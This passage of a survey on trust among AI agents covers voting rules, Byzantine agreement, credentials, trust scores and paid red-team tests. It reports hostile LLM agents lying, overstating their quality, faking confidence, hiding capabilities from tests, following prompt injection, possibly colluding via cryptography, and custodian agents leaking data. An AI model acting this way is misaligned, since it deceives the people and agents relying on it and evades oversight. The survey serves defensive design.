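With eight advisers and a largest possible loss of 100, the second term is 416. The agent could therefore lose several times the largest stake before it learns whom to ignore, even if one adviser is never wrong.

*Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) applies weighted voting to committees of language models. The goal is to match the best committee, not just the best member, since several models together can be more accurate than any one of them. For a question with two options and independent members, the ideal weight of a member that is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A member with accuracy 0.9 has a weight of 2.2, more than the combined weight of five members with accuracy 0.6. The paper's guarantees assume that questions come at random from a fixed distribution and that each member's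 accuracy is fixed, so they don't cover a hostile member that answers correctly until an important question comes up.

This formula gives a negative weight to a member that is usually wrong. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) estimated the reliability of the hostile member of a three-model council at about 0.18, compared with about 0.65 for the honest members. On a two-option question, the hostile member's support for an answer would count against that answer about 2.4 times as much as an honest member's support would count for it. This helps against a persistent liar, but an adaptive liar could start supporting correct answers and so push the council towards wrong ones. Weighted majority doesn't have this weakness because its weights never fall below zero.

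### Opponents that react to the agent's choices

In this field, *regret* usually means the agent's total loss minus what it would have lost by always making the best single choice, assuming the opponent's actions stayed the same. But an adaptive opponent might have acted differently if the agent had chosen differently. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) therefore defines *policy regret*, which compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost if it had made that other choice from the start and the opponent had reacted.

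Suppose one hostile owner controls two suppliers and an agent will place 100 orders. If the first order goes to supplier A, both suppliers deliver defective parts on the other 99. If it goes to supplier B, both deliver good parts throughout. An agent that picks its first supplier by tossing a coin gets 49.5 defective orders on average. Its ordinary regret is zero, because the two suppliers performed equally well after the first order, but its policy regret is 49.5, because ordering only from B would have produced no defective orders. Arora and colleagues use a similar setup to prove that, for any rule, some opponent can make policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

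A guarantee is possible if the opponent reacts only to the agent's current choice and the last few before it. The agent sticks with each choice for a batch of orders and learns from the average result. Early in a batch, the opponent may still be reacting to the previous choice, but after that its behaviour depends only on the current one. In an example with two suppliers, the opponent remembers one previous order and the agent uses EXP3, a standard learning rule. Over 10,000 orders in batches of 16, the formula of Arora and colleagues limits policy regret to 1,887 failed orders, or 0.19 per order. Over a million orders in batches of 74, the limit is 0.04 per order. Few purchasing agents will deal with the same suppliers often enough to benefit from this.

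In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) argue that limited memory is too strong an assumption for repeated games, because an early move can affect later play through a chain of reactions even if each player remembers only a few rounds. They allow opponents to react to longer histories but need other restrictions, such as requiring players to behave similarly after similar histories. A supplier that permanently changes its behaviour after a single trigger would violate this condition.

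Liu and colleagues also show that minimizing ordinary regret can prevent cooperation. In their version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players that minimize it end up betraying each other and earn 0.2 each per round. Two players that start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6 each.

### Agreement among the honest agents

Several agents sometimes have to make the same decision, for example when a firm's purchasing agents place a joint order. A *Byzantine* agent may do anything to prevent this, including telling different agents different things. In 1982, the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published the classical result that, when agents can't sign their messages, honest agents can always agree despite f Byzantine agents only if there are at least 3f + 1 agents in total. Four agents can therefore tolerate one Byzantine agent,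 and seven can tolerate two.

Three agents are too few to tolerate one hostile agent. Suppose A has to tell B and C which supplier to use. B hears "X" from A, but C reports that A told it "Y". Either A told them different things or C is lying, and B can't tell which. A fourth agent, D, solves this. B, C and D tell one another what they heard from A, and each follows the majority. If A is hostile and tells B and C "X" but D "Y", all three see the same reports and choose X. If A is honest and D is hostile, B and C each have two reports of "X" and at most one of "Y". Signatures make agreement easier because they let C prove what A told it.

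If some agents can't communicate directly, the number of Byzantine agents must also be less than half the network's connectivity, which is roughly the number of separate routes between any two agents (*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control*, 2022). A group of seven with a connectivity of four can tolerate only one Byzantine agent, rather than the two it could tolerate if all its agents could communicate directly.

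Byzantine agreement prevents half the firm from ordering from X while the other half orders from Y, but it doesn't ensure that the supplier they agree on is a good choice. If A tells everyone the same lie about a price, the honest agents will all agree on the lie, and if they all read the same forged invoice, they may all agree to pay it.

The theorem also assumes that honest agents follow the protocol exactly, and language models often fail to coordinate. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of small Qwen3 models up to 50 rounds to agree on one of their starting numbers. With no hostile agents, the groups succeeded in only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs. The rate fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of 16. Just mentioning in the prompt that hostile agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4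 to 59.1 per cent.

When Berdoz and colleagues added even one hostile agent to eight honest ones, agreement collapsed, although the hostile agent had to send everyone the same message. Most runs failed because time ran out, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid number. Since every agent could see all the proposals, a fixed rule such as "everyone adopts the lowest number" would have produced agreement in one round when no agent was hostile. It therefore seems better to have ordinary software run the agreement protocol and use the language model only to write each agent's proposal.

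In some protocols for language-model agents, a leader proposes an answer and the others accept or reject it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) warns that several hostile leaders in a row can cause long delays, and that a majority may accept a leader's poor answer. The paper proposes a system without leaders.

### Discarding extreme values

For some decisions, agents only need to settle on a number, such as a fair price. If they just average their numbers, a single agent that never changes its mind can pull the whole group to its value, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The method in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) prevents this without identifying the hostile agent. In each round, an agent discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below it, or all the values on a side that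 has fewer than F. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose F is 1 and an agent's own estimate is 100. Four honest neighbours report 98, 101, 103 and 104, and a hostile one reports 500. The agent discards 98 and 500 and averages the other four numbers, including its own, to get 102. A plain average of all six would be about 168.

If an agent has at most F hostile neighbours, it discards any hostile value higher than every honest one, because that value must be among the F highest. The same is true for low values. Honest agents' estimates therefore always stay within the range spanned by their starting estimates, whatever the network looks like.

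Whether they also converge on one number depends on how they are connected. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight agents in two groups of four, with each agent connected to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. If the groups start with different numbers and F is 2, every agent discards both values from the other group, so the groups never agree, even though no agent is hostile.

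The network needs enough direct links between any two sets of agents, which LeBlanc and colleagues call *robustness*. If all agents are directly linked and hostile ones must send everyone the same value, this condition is equivalent to an honest majority, so a group of seven can tolerate three hostile members. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) explains that a stronger condition is sufficient when there may be more hostile agents overall but no agent has more than F of them as neighbours.

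The guarantee is weak when honest agents disagree widely. If their estimates run from 50 to 150, a hostile agent can pull the result far without leaving that range. The rule also discards an extreme value from a lone honest agent with good reason to report it, such as a buyer that knows the price is about to triple.

### Discarding poor answers

Answers in words have no highest or lowest value, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea by having each agent score its neighbours' answers with its own language model. The agent discards up to F answers that score lower than its own and uses the rest to revise its answer.

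*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reported good results from an earlier method, which weights answers by the agents' confidence, even when six out of seven agents were faulty. Lee and colleagues had the hostile agents always report full confidence. On mathematics competition problems, with four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol and three hostile ones, most of the honest agents reached the right answer on 10 per cent of problems under the confidence-weighted method and on 93.3 per cent under the new one.

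However, each honest agent had solved every problem before the discussion, so even with the better method they would have done best to ignore one another. Discussion was more useful in groups with weaker honest members. On another set of mathematics problems, with one hostile agent in a group of seven, it raised the weaker agents' accuracy from about 43 per cent to between 55 and 60 per cent, and the stronger agents' from 68 to about 71 per cent. Six rounds took 91 model calls, whereas one independent answer from each agent would have taken seven.

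The mathematical guarantee covers only scores. Any answer that a reliable agent keeps will score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. If the scoring model can't recognize a well-written false proof, the guarantee doesn't protect against it. The hostile agents in the tests reused a weak model's answers and didn't try to write answers that would score well.

### Evidence that hostile agents can't influence

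*Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) shows that honest agents can agree even when most of the group is hostile, if they have separate evidence about who is honest. Each message comes with an observation between 0 and 1, which averages more than 1/2 for honest senders and less than 1/2 for hostile ones. An agent subtracts 1/2 from each observation, adds up the results for each neighbour, and ignores any neighbour whose total is negative.

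If the observations average 0.5 + d for honest senders and 0.5 − d for hostile ones, the probability of misjudging a given neighbour after N observations is at most

exp(−2Nd²)

With d = 0.1 and N = 500, this is 0.000045. In a fully connected group of ten honest and 20 hostile agents, the honest agents make 290 such judgements, so the probability that any of them is wrong at that point is at most 1.3 per cent. If d is only 0.01, the same accuracy takes 50,000 observations. The honest agents must also be able to reach one another without going through hostile ones. Values from misjudged neighbours can still affect the final result, but this effect shrinks rapidly if the agents collect more observations before they start averaging.

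The result depends on the assumption that hostile agents can't influence the evidence. Yemini and colleagues have in mind robots that can be located by the direction of their radio signals. If one robot pretends to be ten, all ten signals come from the same place, whatever the robot claims in its messages. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023) surveys similar results for other tasks that physical systems perform together.

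Software agents rarely have such evidence. A buyer could use inspection results instead, but a supplier can influence those by behaving well for a while. Its good record would then offset later betrayals, as it does under a Beta score without forgetting. The theorem doesn't cover such a supplier because it assumes the observations about each agent follow the same distribution throughout.

### Influence that advisers have to earn

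The *influence limiter* restricts how much harm an adviser can do after it has earned trust. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, designed it for websites that predict how much a user will like something from other people's ratings. The system records how each rating changes the prediction. When the user later rates the item, the system can calculate whether that change made the prediction better or worse. It then limits the rater's influence on the next item, so that the most harm it can do is

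its net contribution so far + c/n

Here n is the number of false identities the designer wants to guard against, and c is the most damage they may do in total. With n = 1,000 and c = 1, every rater starts with an allowance of 0.001. A rater that has reduced prediction errors by 0.5 can then do up to 0.501 of harm, but the user will be at most 0.001 worse off overall. An attacker can still betray the trust it has earned, but it must first provide almost as much benefit as the harm it goes on to do. The guarantee holds even if there are no honest raters.

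For a purchasing agent, the system would have to measure errors in money to limit the damage from value imbalance. An adviser that had saved the client 95 on small jobs could then cost the client at most 95 plus the starting allowance on a large job.

But the system loses useful information from honest newcomers, because they start with almost no influence. Suppose a rater can double its allowance with each helpful rating. It needs 10 helpful ratings to get from 0.001 to 1, and 20 if the designer wants protection against a million false identities. Resnick and Sami proved that some such loss is unavoidable, because an informed rater may look no different for a long time from one that guesses at random. The loss grows with the logarithm of n/c, so a system that is safe against an unlimited number of identities would have to ignore everyone.

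The limiter counts only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker that knows how the system combines ratings might cause more damage with a rating that distorts later predictions, a problem Resnick and Sami leave open. The limiter also depends on the user eventually finding out how good each item was.

### The guarantees compared

| Result | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
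| Weighted majority | At most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes | Someone reveals every outcome; one adviser is good; no new identities | Counts all mistakes equally; ignores how opponents would have reacted to other choices |
| Learning in batches | Policy regret per round shrinks towards zero | The opponent reacts only to recent choices | Takes many rounds; fails if one early choice has permanent effects |
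| Byzantine agreement without signatures | Honest agents reach the same decision | At least 3f + 1 agents; enough separate routes; honest agents follow the protocol exactly | The decision can be wrong |
| Discarding extreme values | Honest agents settle on a number within the range of their starting values | At most F hostile agents; a robust network | Needs numerical answers; may silence a lone honest witness |
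| Outside evidence | Honest agents agree even if most agents are hostile | Independent evidence that is right on average and that hostile agents can't influence | Such evidence is rare for software agents |
| Influence limiter | Up to n false identities do at most c of immediate damage in total | The user eventually learns how good each item was | Loses information from honest newcomers; ignores effects on later predictions |

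## What can be checked or limited instead of trusted?

Weighted majority and the influence limiter both need someone to reveal how each decision turned out. If that takes months or never happens, a purchasing agent can ask its suppliers for something other than a good record. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six bases on which one agent can rely on another. One is a credential, which Hu and Rong call a "Brief".

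| Basis | Example | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A supplier's agent lists its skills and delivery times | What the agent says about itself | Whether any of it is true |
| Brief | An industry body certifies the supplier | That an issuer once vouched for it | Whether the issuer was careful, and what has changed since |
| Proof | A signed message, or a cryptographic proof that a calculation is correct | That the message or calculation is genuine | Whether the inputs were true |
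| Stake | A deposit that the supplier loses if it cheats | That proven cheating has a price | Cheating that nobody proves, or that earns more than the deposit |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier customers | How the supplier treated them, if they report honestly | What it will do next |
| Constraint | The buyer's software blocks any order above $500 | A ceiling on some kinds of loss | Any harm below the ceiling |

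A constraint is the only safeguard that doesn't depend on any belief about the supplier. If the software blocks large orders, the same limit applies whether the supplier is honest or lying.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They would require proofs and stakes for actions that could do serious harm, and use reputation only to rank candidates. Their paper compares designs and reports no experiments, so this advice rests on argument.

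### What current protocols provide

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, relies mostly on what agents claim about themselves and on limits to what they may do. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its identity, skills and contact details. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents cooperate on the basis of these "declared capabilities" and don't have to reveal their plans or reasoning. The protocol also requires an authorization check on every operation, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), and an agent can demand different permissions for each skill. Owners can sign their cards so that others notice tampering, but a supplier with no stock can still sign a card that promises next-day delivery, because a signature doesn't verify the card's claims.

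The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, provides signed evidence of what a user has authorized, such as a spending limit. Hu and Rong point out that this evidence proves the user's consent but not that the agent reasoned correctly.

ERC-8004, the standard behind the public registry with so many suspected Sybil reviewers, also provides for independent checks. In the draft by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), a validator examines an agent's work and records a result from 0 to 100. The validator can repeat the job, with a stake to lose if it reports falsely, or check evidence from secure hardware that a particular program ran. Repeating the job works for calculations but not for physical tasks such as delivering steel brackets. The draft defines only how agents request and record these checks, and leaves the penalties to other systems. Ethereum's later text of *ERC-8004*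 adds cryptographic proofs that a model computed its output correctly.

All these checks need to apply to the agent that does the work. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, software version, permitted tasks and record, not just a name or an account. Otherwise a supplier could earn a certificate with one model and do the work with a cheaper one.

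### Choosing by self-reported quality

Choosing agents by what they claim about their own quality can be worse than choosing at random. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which made their claims the highest. Over 100 tasks, random choice gave an average quality of 0.68, while choosing the agent with the highest claim gave 0.55, because every task went to an agent that overstated its quality.

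Prakash calls this the *provenance paradox*. Choosing agents by their self-reports did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 combinations of group size, share of dishonest agents and degree of exaggeration, mostly where at least 30 per cent of the agents were dishonest. When few agents exaggerated, or they exaggerated only slightly, relying on unverified claims could still beat random choice.

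The proposed remedy is to label every quality score with its source: the agent itself, the system's own observations, a trusted third party or an external benchmark. A buyer can then ignore self-reported scores and rely on *attested* ones, which someone else has confirmed. In Prakash's simulation, attested scores raised average quality to 0.95. However, the simulation didn't include a certifier and gave the buyer the true scores, so 0.95 is what perfect attestation would achieve.

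Imperfect attestation could still help. Suppose a certifier wrongly confirms each exaggerated claim with probability e, and any exaggerator that gets through wins all the work and delivers a quality of 0.55. With three exaggerators, average quality is

0.95 × (1 − e)³ + 0.55 × (1 − (1 − e)³)

Average quality is 0.84 when e is 0.1, and it stays above 0.68 until e reaches about 0.31. But a hostile owner can apply under many names. With 30 exaggerators and an e of 0.1, at least one would get through 96 per cent of the time, and average quality would fall to 0.57.

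Prakash also ran ten reasoning tasks with real models: Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a second Haiku that had to answer in one or two sentences but claimed the highest quality. Sonnet graded the answers out of 10. Choosing models by their claims scored 8.90, while choosing at random and choosing by attested scores both scored 9.30. This small test supports the warning about claims but gives no evidence that attestation beats random choice.

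The second part of the remedy is a *delegation contract*, which states a task's objective, budget and deadline, and what happens if the agent breaks the terms. In one example, a client allows 6,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) for a summary, but the agent uses 8,200. The client's software rejects the result as a violation but keeps the text in case the client wants it anyway.

Such a contract works only for terms the client can measure. Prakash acknowledges that an agent can misreport how many tokens it used, and that the success criteria are free text that no program can check. The contract can also limit how many times agents pass on a task, but nothing enforces this limit yet.

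### Why an attested agent can still deceive

An attestation confirms a particular fact, but the agent can still lie about something else. As Hu and Rong put it, "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment." Suppose a supplier's agent tells a buyer that 500 brackets are in stock when there are none. A certificate can prove which company owns the agent, secure hardware can prove which program it runs, and a signature can prove that it sent the message. A cryptographic proof can even show that it added up its stock figures correctly. All of these can be genuine even though the claim is false, because the owner entered false figures or told the agent to lie.

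They describe other gaps too. A credential can outlast the good behaviour that earned it, and an agent can log only the actions that make it look good. A certified agent can also follow instructions that someone has hidden in the text it reads, which is called *prompt injection*.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains a further limit of certifying an agent's ability by testing it. One successful demonstration proves that an agent has a capability, but tests can't rule out a capability that the agent has reason to hide. A certifier's benchmark therefore has the same weakness as the warm-up test that an adaptive attacker passed by answering honestly until the test ended.

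Attestation is most useful after a lie is discovered. A signed stock figure is evidence in a dispute, and an owner with a verified identity can't escape responsibility by renaming its agent.

### More trust, more disclosure

An agent that trusts too readily can do harm even if nobody lies to it. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studies conversations in which one agent holds confidential data and another needs help with a task. For example, a project manager's agent needs to know what a team costs. The agent holding the data could give the total payroll, which is all the task requires, or send everybody's name and salary.

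The researchers set the custodian's trust in the other agent at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They ran 1,488 conversations in 19 scenarios, using four language models and three software frameworks for running agents. They measured two things:

- The *over-exposure rate* is the share of conversations in which the custodian's final answer goes beyond the minimum necessary information.
- *Authorization drift* is the variance of that rate across the three trust levels. It is the average of the squared differences between each level's rate and the mean rate.

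These are the results with one framework, AgentScope:

| Model | Over-exposure, trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.027 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.078 |

The framework could affect disclosure as much as the trust level did. With trust at 0.1, DeepSeek disclosed too much in 12 per cent of conversations under AgentScope and in 38 per cent under AutoGen. That 26-point gap equals the average effect, across the three frameworks, of raising trust from 0.1 to 0.9. Urgent or unexpected requests led to more over-exposure (0.41) than impersonation attempts (0.20), which the custodian could recognize more easily.

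The experiment's design produced part of the effect of trust, because the trust setting also controlled how strictly the custodian guarded its data and how much detail it gave. The rates are also upper limits, because the strictest version of the measure counts any sensitive information.

Xu and colleagues also report that trust improved cooperation, but their evidence is doubtful. The success rates they give for Llama, 0.05 at low trust and 0.71 at high trust, are identical to the model's over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite plots over-exposure. The study shows that these trust settings increased disclosure, but not that they helped agents finish their tasks.

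The researchers tried two defences. One splits sensitive data among several custodians, so that no single agent can reveal all of it. The other adds a guardian agent that coaches the custodian and checks its answers before it sends them.

| Defence | DeepSeek, trust 0.1 | DeepSeek, trust 0.9 | Llama, trust 0.1 | Llama, trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Split data | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
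| Guardian | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Xu and colleagues recommend splitting the data as the main defence because it reduced drift the most, by 80 per cent for DeepSeek and 88 per cent for Llama. But part of that reduction came from greater over-exposure at low trust, and an agent that leaked every time would have no drift. Averaged over the three trust levels, the guardian left less over-exposure than splitting did for both models.

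For a task like the payroll question, a constraint would be safer than either. If the custodian can only call a program that returns the total, it can't reveal anyone's salary, no matter how much it trusts the agent asking.

### Permissions that follow the lowest score

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying an agent's permissions to five trust scores: the accuracy of its statements, its cooperative behaviour, how well it keeps to its role, its accountability to other agents, and its compliance with institutional rules. Evidence loses weight as it ages and, as in DynaTrust, a failure counts for more than a success.

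The system then combines the scores so that a good one can't make up for a very bad one. It first discounts each score according to the scores it depends on. If the other four depend only on accuracy, each becomes

own score × (1 − c × (1 − accuracy score))

where c, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the dependence. The composite is a kind of average that stays close to the lowest score:

composite = (Σ wᵢtᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

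Here tᵢ is a discounted score, wᵢ is its weight, and p is negative (−6 in the paper's simulation). The weights sum to 1 and shift towards the kind of failure that has recently caused the most harm.

Suppose an agent scores 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for everything else, c is 0.5, and the weights are equal. The four high scores drop to 0.585 and the composite is 0.39. A plain average of the original scores would be 0.78. The agent keeps a permission only while its composite score and any individual scores the permission requires stay above set thresholds. The system checks this after every step.

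The evidence comes from a simulation of a single agent, with no language model. For 80 steps, the agent was about 90 per cent reliable in every respect. Its accuracy then fell to 30 per cent while it remained cooperative. Over 400 runs, the system took an average of 3.1 steps to withdraw a risky permission. A system that scored only cooperative behaviour would not have withdrawn it.

Such a fast reaction may also make honest agents lose permissions. With the simulation's settings, three steps of poor accuracy lower the accuracy score only from about 0.75 to 0.68, so the agent must have been close to losing the permission while it was still honest. Two ordinary mistakes in a row would lower the score just as much. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often honest agents lost permissions.

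They also assume that the system has an informative check for each score. For accuracy, this means that someone or something has to notice false statements. Suppose the check notices only a share d of them. An agent that is wrong 70 per cent of the time then appears to be wrong only 70d per cent of the time, and with the simulation's threefold penalty, its accuracy score settles near

(1 − 0.7d) / (1 + 1.4d)

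| Share of false statements noticed | Long-run accuracy score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.13 |
| Half | 0.38 |
| A quarter | 0.61 |
| One in seven | 0.75 |

The agent in the last row has the same score as the simulation's honest agent, so it would keep its permissions. Even perfect detection doesn't expose a selective liar in time, because a supplier that lies about one important order in 20 would have an accuracy score of about 0.86, higher than the honest agent's.

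Nipu and colleagues write that their method breaks the trust paradox, but they didn't test it on Xu and colleagues' scenarios. In the ordinary requests in those scenarios, the agent asking for data did nothing wrong, so its scores would have stayed high and the custodian could have kept telling it too much. Nipu and colleagues' method is better suited to an agent that becomes unreliable in a way that a check can detect.

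### Dealing with strangers

The number of available checks depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems under one organization, systems under rules agreed by several organizations, and open environments with no common authority. They argue that in open environments a hostile agent can easily manipulate any judgement based on its behaviour. The most reliable policy is therefore to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems.

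An organization that still wants to operate there has two options. It can give its agent a narrow job, few tools and fixed message formats, and accept that the agent will be less useful. Or it can join voluntary schemes that verify identities and share reputations. These schemes are immature. No widely trusted body issues credentials to agents, and there is no reliable way to notify everyone when a credential is no longer valid. Reid and colleagues also found no working reputation system that both resists Sybil attacks and encourages negative reports. On Moltbook, the social platform for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

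Limits also have to be up to date. In one of the report's examples, a company authorizes its procurement agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realizes during the negotiations that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again just before committing would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have let the company cancel.

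Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting how much an agent risks with unknown partners. A limit for each supplier isn't enough when an attacker can easily create new identities. If a buyer risks at most $50 on any new supplier, an attacker with 1,000 identities could still take $50,000. A limit of $500 on all unverified suppliers together caps the loss at $500, but honest newcomers must then compete for the same $500.

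Hu and Rong similarly propose four tiers of protection based on the possible harm. For public queries, claims and credentials are enough. Small, reversible payments need signed instructions and perhaps a small deposit. Actions with serious consequences need proofs and a stake that matches the worst possible loss, and life-critical actions also need human approval. Software has to enforce the move to a higher tier before the agent acts. It should also add up related actions, or an attacker could split a $10,000 order into 100 orders of $100 and stay in a low tier.

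### A test with paid attackers

Few experiments show how such protections hold up against opponents that study them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is preparing a large test. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a programme with nearly £50 million for the test, open-source tools and basic research. The programme's centrepiece is the Arena, a physical space in the UK where AI agents will run organizations in a small economy, trading, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. Some teams will try to run successful organizations, while others will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to do so in early 2027.

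Under the scoring described in ARIA's programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), ordinary participants earn marks both for completing their tasks and for obeying a security policy, such as not leaking data. An agent that refuses every deal would therefore do badly, as would one that accepts everything. The attacking teams' only goal is to make other agents break their policies.

ARIA also wants agents to be able to make verifiable commitments, such as deleting a customer's financial history after a lending decision. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an early ARIA project on contracts between language-model agents that don't trust each other. ARIA acknowledges that the same tools could be dangerous, since agents that know cryptography might use it to collude against people.

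Paying people to find weaknesses should produce more capable opponents than the agents scripted to lie in most experiments. Rare failures will still be hard to find. If an attack works once in 200 sessions, testers have only a 39 per cent chance of seeing it in 100 sessions. ARIA may run challenges several times to get statistically reliable results, but it would need hundreds of runs for failures this rare.
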